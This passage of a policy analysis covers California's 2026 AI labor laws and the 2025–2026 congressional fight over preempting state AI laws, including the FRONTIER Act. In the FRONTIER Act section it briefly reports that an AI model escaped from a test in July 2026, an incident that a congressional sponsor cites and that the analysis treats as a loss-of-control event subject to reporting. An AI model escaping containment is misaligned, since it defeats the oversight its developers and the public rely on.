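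The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) also listed measures for particular jobs, such as a law that keeps clinical decisions with licensed health workers and another that stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI. Merchant (2026) reported in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said there was much more to do. One obvious omission is hiring, which SB 947's rules on human review do not cover.

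### Employers' objections

Employers mainly complain that the rules cover too much. Waddell and colleagues noted that a fixed questionnaire could count as an automated-decision system under California's employment rules simply because applicants fill it in on a computer. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said SB 947 would impose heavy costs on businesses of every size, even for low-risk tools. Public employers, including associations of cities, counties and school administrators, also opposed the bill. The definitions are broad, but an employer using a harmless questionnaire has little to fear from a rule against discrimination, and SB 947's main duties apply only when software drives a decision to discipline or dismiss someone.

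A more practical objection is that there might not yet be enough credible outside auditors to do the testing. An employment lawyer who made this point to Bloomberg Government advised employers to question vendors closely about their own tests. That advice is sensible for a small company, which may hire too few people to measure a disparity reliably. A vendor with hundreds of customers has far more data and, after *Mobley*, more reason to check for disparities.

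The coalition also warned that regulation could discourage tools that reduce bias. Some software may well be fairer than a manager's first impression. But an employer can show this only by comparing results, and California's rules let it use good test results in its defense. Some products also have problems more basic than bias. The committee's analysis cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who kept getting high scores from a hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

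Unions argued that unsupervised AI decisions were already common. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12 percent of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder is a commercial résumé site, so its survey is weak evidence of how often this happens across the economy.

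The final version of SB 947 gives little support to the coalition's June prediction that any misstep would lead to costly litigation, even for the smallest employers. Only the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law. They can seek remedies such as reinstatement, but the civil penalty for a violation is $500. Employers face much more expensive lawsuits under the older anti-discrimination statutes, which let workers and applicants sue directly.

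## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Congress could override the AI rules that California, New York, Illinois and other states have written, and it considered a broad override in 2025. Civil-rights and AI safety organizations both fought it because, with Biden's order revoked, most of the new rules they wanted were coming from the states. Deciding whether to oppose an override became harder for the safety organizations in 2026, when members of Congress offered federal rules on frontier models in return for overriding state ones.

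### The 2025 moratorium

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban's central clause, quoted by Hung (2026) in a Georgetown law journal, would have stopped states and localities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Federal law usually overrides state rules that conflict with it, but this clause would have blocked state rules even where Congress had written none of its own.

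The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws covered "automated decision systems", which included the résumé scorers and tenant-screening programs that concerned civil-rights groups. It would have made Colorado's 2024 act and Illinois's law on AI in hiring unenforceable before they took effect. It would also have blocked two bills on frontier models that had not yet become law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The ban exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like anything else, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under an older anti-discrimination statute.

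The House passed the bill with the ban in it. Senate rules let this kind of bill pass by a simple majority but restrict it to budget matters, so senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. In the last days of negotiation, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn shortened the ban to five years and exempted child-safety and other general laws, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

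More than 130 organizations responded to the next version within days, in a letter dated 30 June and posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). They argued that the exemption would not protect the laws it was meant to save. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, burdens AI by design because it was written to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. They also doubted that the funding would make rules uniform across states. The new fund held $500 million, or $10 million per state if split equally. States with large budgets and their own AI laws could refuse the money, and companies would still have faced different rules in different states.

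### The coalition and the vote

The signers included the AI safety groups Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, along with the NAACP, Accountable Tech, Consumer Reports and the American Federation of Teachers. Their letter focuses on children, artists and consumers, subjects on which the groups could hope to win Republican votes, and mentions neither algorithmic discrimination nor catastrophic risk. Encode made a similar choice in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, where it warned about deepfake pornography and scams against older people.

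Civil-rights groups also opposed overriding state AI laws. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter to Congress, stressed that AI was shaping decisions in hiring, housing, health care, policing and finance. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights recalled in *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws* that it had led 60 civil-rights organizations against the ban. Amazon and Google workers supported another letter, which had more than 140 signers, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*.

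Conservative opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws probably had more influence in a Republican Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objecting that Congress would block state efforts against the worst abuses of large technology companies with no federal safeguards to replace them. The list also includes 260 state lawmakers.

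Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption also voted to remove the ban once the deal had collapsed. The vote was still a serious defeat for preemption after weeks of lobbying.

### The defense bill and the December order

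Republican leaders tried again in November, circulating new language to override state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The text that negotiators released on 7 December left it out.

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot override state law by decree, so the order put pressure on the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money from a federal broadband program that remained after they had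 paid to build networks. The order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs, and asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, among other subjects.

California had the most to lose from an override because, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

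The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published a joint response to the order from leaders of eight civil-rights organizations. In it, the leaders mistakenly call the order Executive Order 14179, which is the January 2025 order that replaced Biden's. They argued that only an act of Congress can override state law, and that Trump had implicitly admitted this by asking for a bill. They accused him of directing agencies to manufacture a conflict between state and federal law, and of singling out laws against algorithmic discrimination. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee, called the order "a virtual invitation to discrimination".

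Their legal argument is sound but limited. The order did not cancel any state law, yet a state could lose money or face an expensive lawsuit long before a court decided whether its law was valid. The poll the leaders cited is weaker support. In it, 81 percent of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but the wording invites agreement, and the order contained no ten-year ban.

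Safety organizations made much the same objections. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, expected the order to fail in court and complained that it attacked state safeguards without offering a federal replacement. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the order a gift to powerful people in Silicon Valley.

Neither community rejected national rules on principle. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference said her organization would oppose any ban on local rules while there were no federal ones, and named the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill in Congress, as the kind of safeguard it wanted. Derrick Johnson of the NAACP wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The safety organizations' objection also depended on the lack of a federal replacement, so a serious federal bill on frontier models could satisfy them without giving the civil-rights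 groups anything.

### What the order achieved

The order did not stop states from regulating AI, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so despite the president's warning. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced that act before any court ruled on it.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its policy statement. The commission relied on implied preemption, under which a federal law can override a conflicting state law even if it has no explicit provision to do so. It saw a conflict between laws like Colorado's and the federal ban on deceiving consumers. EPIC, the privacy group, answered that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A court would probably give the statement little weight, since it is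 only the commission's view of an old statute. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the commission's theory or the task force would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

Supporters of preemption had a better argument than the order's legal theories. In January 2026 the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (2026), which campaigns against public spending and regulation, published a coalition letter saying that large companies can absorb the cost of many different state laws but startups cannot. This is a reasonable complaint about broad laws such as Colorado's 2024 act, which also covered small developers. It applies less to the state frontier laws, which impose most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

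The White House sent Congress its own recommendations on 20 March, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said they offered little protection. In June, a bill that combined preemption with substantial duties for AI companies had both Republican and Democratic sponsors for the first time.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan said Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking ability, had persuaded her to back a federal bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) by Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies catastrophic risks from AI.

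The 269-page draft would have given safety organizations much of what they had asked for since the revocation. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, as in California. Every six months, they would have to hire a federally licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft would write CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, into law and give it $100 million a year and power over the auditors.

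Bullock thought these provisions considerably stronger than the state laws they copied. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its precautions, and California can do little about that. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks. Illinois requires audits, but Bullock expected auditors there to compete for customers by being lenient, because the AI companies choose and pay them. A federal licensing body could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the license of an auditor who approved everything.

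In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still enforce rules on deployment and use, as well as general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labor and privacy.

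### Which state laws would fall

The sponsors described a narrow override. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and preempt California's law on training-data summaries and part of its law on labeling AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, a state could no longer enforce its own version, although its attorney general could help enforce the federal one.

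Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly, by asking what a state law does in practice. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California said it was regulating sales, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule on deploying AI would be invalid if a company could realistically obey it only by changing how it trained its model.

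Hiring software illustrates where the draft's line between use and development might fall. Suppose one state forbids employers to use hiring software with an unjustified disparate impact, and another forbids developers to build it. The first rule would probably survive because an employer can comply by switching to different software, which makes it a rule about use. A developer can comply with the second rule only by changing the software, which is development. The draft would have left Illinois's and New Jersey's rules for employers largely alone, but it would have stopped any state from reviving the part of Colorado's 2024 duty of care that covered developers.

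Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July, when they introduced a shorter bill called the FRONTIER Act. The table compares how broadly each proposal would override state laws. It treats state laws passed since 2025 as if they had existed when the House approved its moratorium.

| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
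| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Blocked | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| California's AB 2013, on training-data summaries | Blocked | Blocked | Apparently kept |
| California's SB 942, on labeling AI content | Blocked | Partly blocked | Apparently kept |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked at least in part, according to Bullock | Apparently kept |
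| Texas's 2025 AI act | Blocked | Almost certainly blocked where it regulates developers, according to Bullock | Apparently kept |
| State child-safety laws on chatbots | Mostly blocked | Uncertain | Kept |
| Illinois's HB 3773, on AI in employment | Blocked | Probably kept, as a rule on use | Kept |
| General anti-discrimination statutes | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Some early coverage missed how much state law the June draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, which Trahan's office had listed among the laws to federalize. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged the draft's preemption clause far narrower than the 2025 moratorium but warned that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

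### The alliance against the June draft

The main safety groups did not take the offer. Carson said in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and called this "a generational mistake". His organization had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state and gathered petitions there with Encode, Public Citizen and others.

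Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and supported the audits, but opposed the override. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection. Bullock also opposed the override, but on safety grounds alone. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still thought it would do more harm than good. He was most concerned that it would block laws states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the models became more dangerous.

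On 18 June more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft, as Demand Progress reported in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signers included the Service Employees International Union, AFSCME, the Communications Workers of America, the National Employment Law Project, the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their letter, available in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, makes two main arguments.

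The first argument is that state laws regulating how AI is deployed also regulate, in practice, how it is developed. Under this argument, if a state forbids an algorithm that denies loans because of race, or a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon, the company has to comply during training. That is overstated, because a lender can stop using a biased program and a developer can add filters after training. But AI companies' own safety frameworks rely heavily on training, so the companies could plausibly make this argument in court against many state laws.

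The letter's other argument is that a state attorney general with a small budget may not bring a case if it means years of litigation over what counts as development. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," the letter says. This is a strong objection to any vaguely worded override, and the sponsors could answer it only by naming the laws or subjects they meant to cover.

The signers also complained that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe. The complaint had some merit, although auditors would have had to judge each company's precautions. Bullock, who admired the audit system, found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate.

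Labor leaders were blunter. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry and gave it a "hard no". The Consumer Federation of America said in its *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* that the bill would create a weak and convoluted system that let AI companies keep doing as they pleased.

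The draft had little support elsewhere. NetChoice, a technology trade group, feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. A commission of House Democrats said the bill did not meet "the enormity of the moment".

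The alliance held in June partly because the override was broad. It threatened laws that mattered to parents, artists, workers and civil-rights groups, while the federal rules offered in exchange dealt mainly with frontier models. Bullock thought an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only state laws on frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

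Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, which tested that prediction. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited a model's escape from a test that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill sorts developers by how much they earn and how much they spend on AI over three years:

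| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain a licensed organization to assess its precautions continuously |

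The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some companies that are exempt from most of the duties in California's SB 53. A startup that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill, but its revenue is too low for most of SB 53's duties. The bill's summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring that anyone be hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July escape, which a California official said fell below that state's threshold.

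The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge it in court. In June 2026 the Trump administration had improvised such a power by using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thought this showed why Congress should write a proper procedure.

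The FRONTIER Act would override only "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the summary, the override is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But a court might read "new" as sparing duties those laws already impose. The bill expressly keeps general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own use of AI.

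In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers and civil-society advocates with improving the bill. At least one opponent softened its tone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had called the June draft a generational mistake, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The title is not an endorsement, but it suggests that the group hopes to fix the bill.

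The civil-rights groups have less to fear from the FRONTIER Act's narrower override, which would leave Colorado's notices, Illinois's hiring law and New Jersey's disparate-impact rules in place. They also have little to gain, because the bill contains no duty to test for discrimination. In negotiating over it, the safety organizations would mostly be conceding state laws that they themselves support. If the two camps split over such a bill, the civil-rights groups would lose an ally more than they would lose legal protection, though they could need that ally if Congress later returned to a broader ban.

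### The Senate draft

Meanwhile, Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill in the Senate, which would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report of 11 September. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models.

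The duty of care that Colorado abandoned covered discrimination, while the one in the Senate draft would cover catastrophic risks. Cruz wrote that he and the other two were working on biological and nuclear threats. Nothing reported about the draft would help a job applicant rejected because of discrimination.

The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear which laws the override would cover, and organizations on either side had little to endorse or oppose. If the override were only as broad as the duty, it would affect the three state frontier laws and little else. If it resembled the 2025 ban that Cruz had championed, it would also affect state rules on hiring software. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers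 work with government experts to verify and test their models.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it has been since its introduction.

The November elections changed its prospects by giving Democrats control of the House from January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This is close to what the NAACP asked for in December 2025 and what the 130 groups asked for in June 2026, so it could reunite the two communities behind a federal bill.

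Making the federal rules a floor would also remove much of what the FRONTIER Act's Republican and industry supporters want. Obernolte presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, but a floor would let each state add to the federal rules. Any bill would still need to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature.

A federal floor would be hard to apply as well. New York's law has a short deadline for reporting incidents but no whistleblower protections of its own. If Congress compared whole laws, someone would have to decide whether New York's was more protective overall. Comparing them provision by provision would be simpler, because New York could keep its deadline and federal law would supply the rest.
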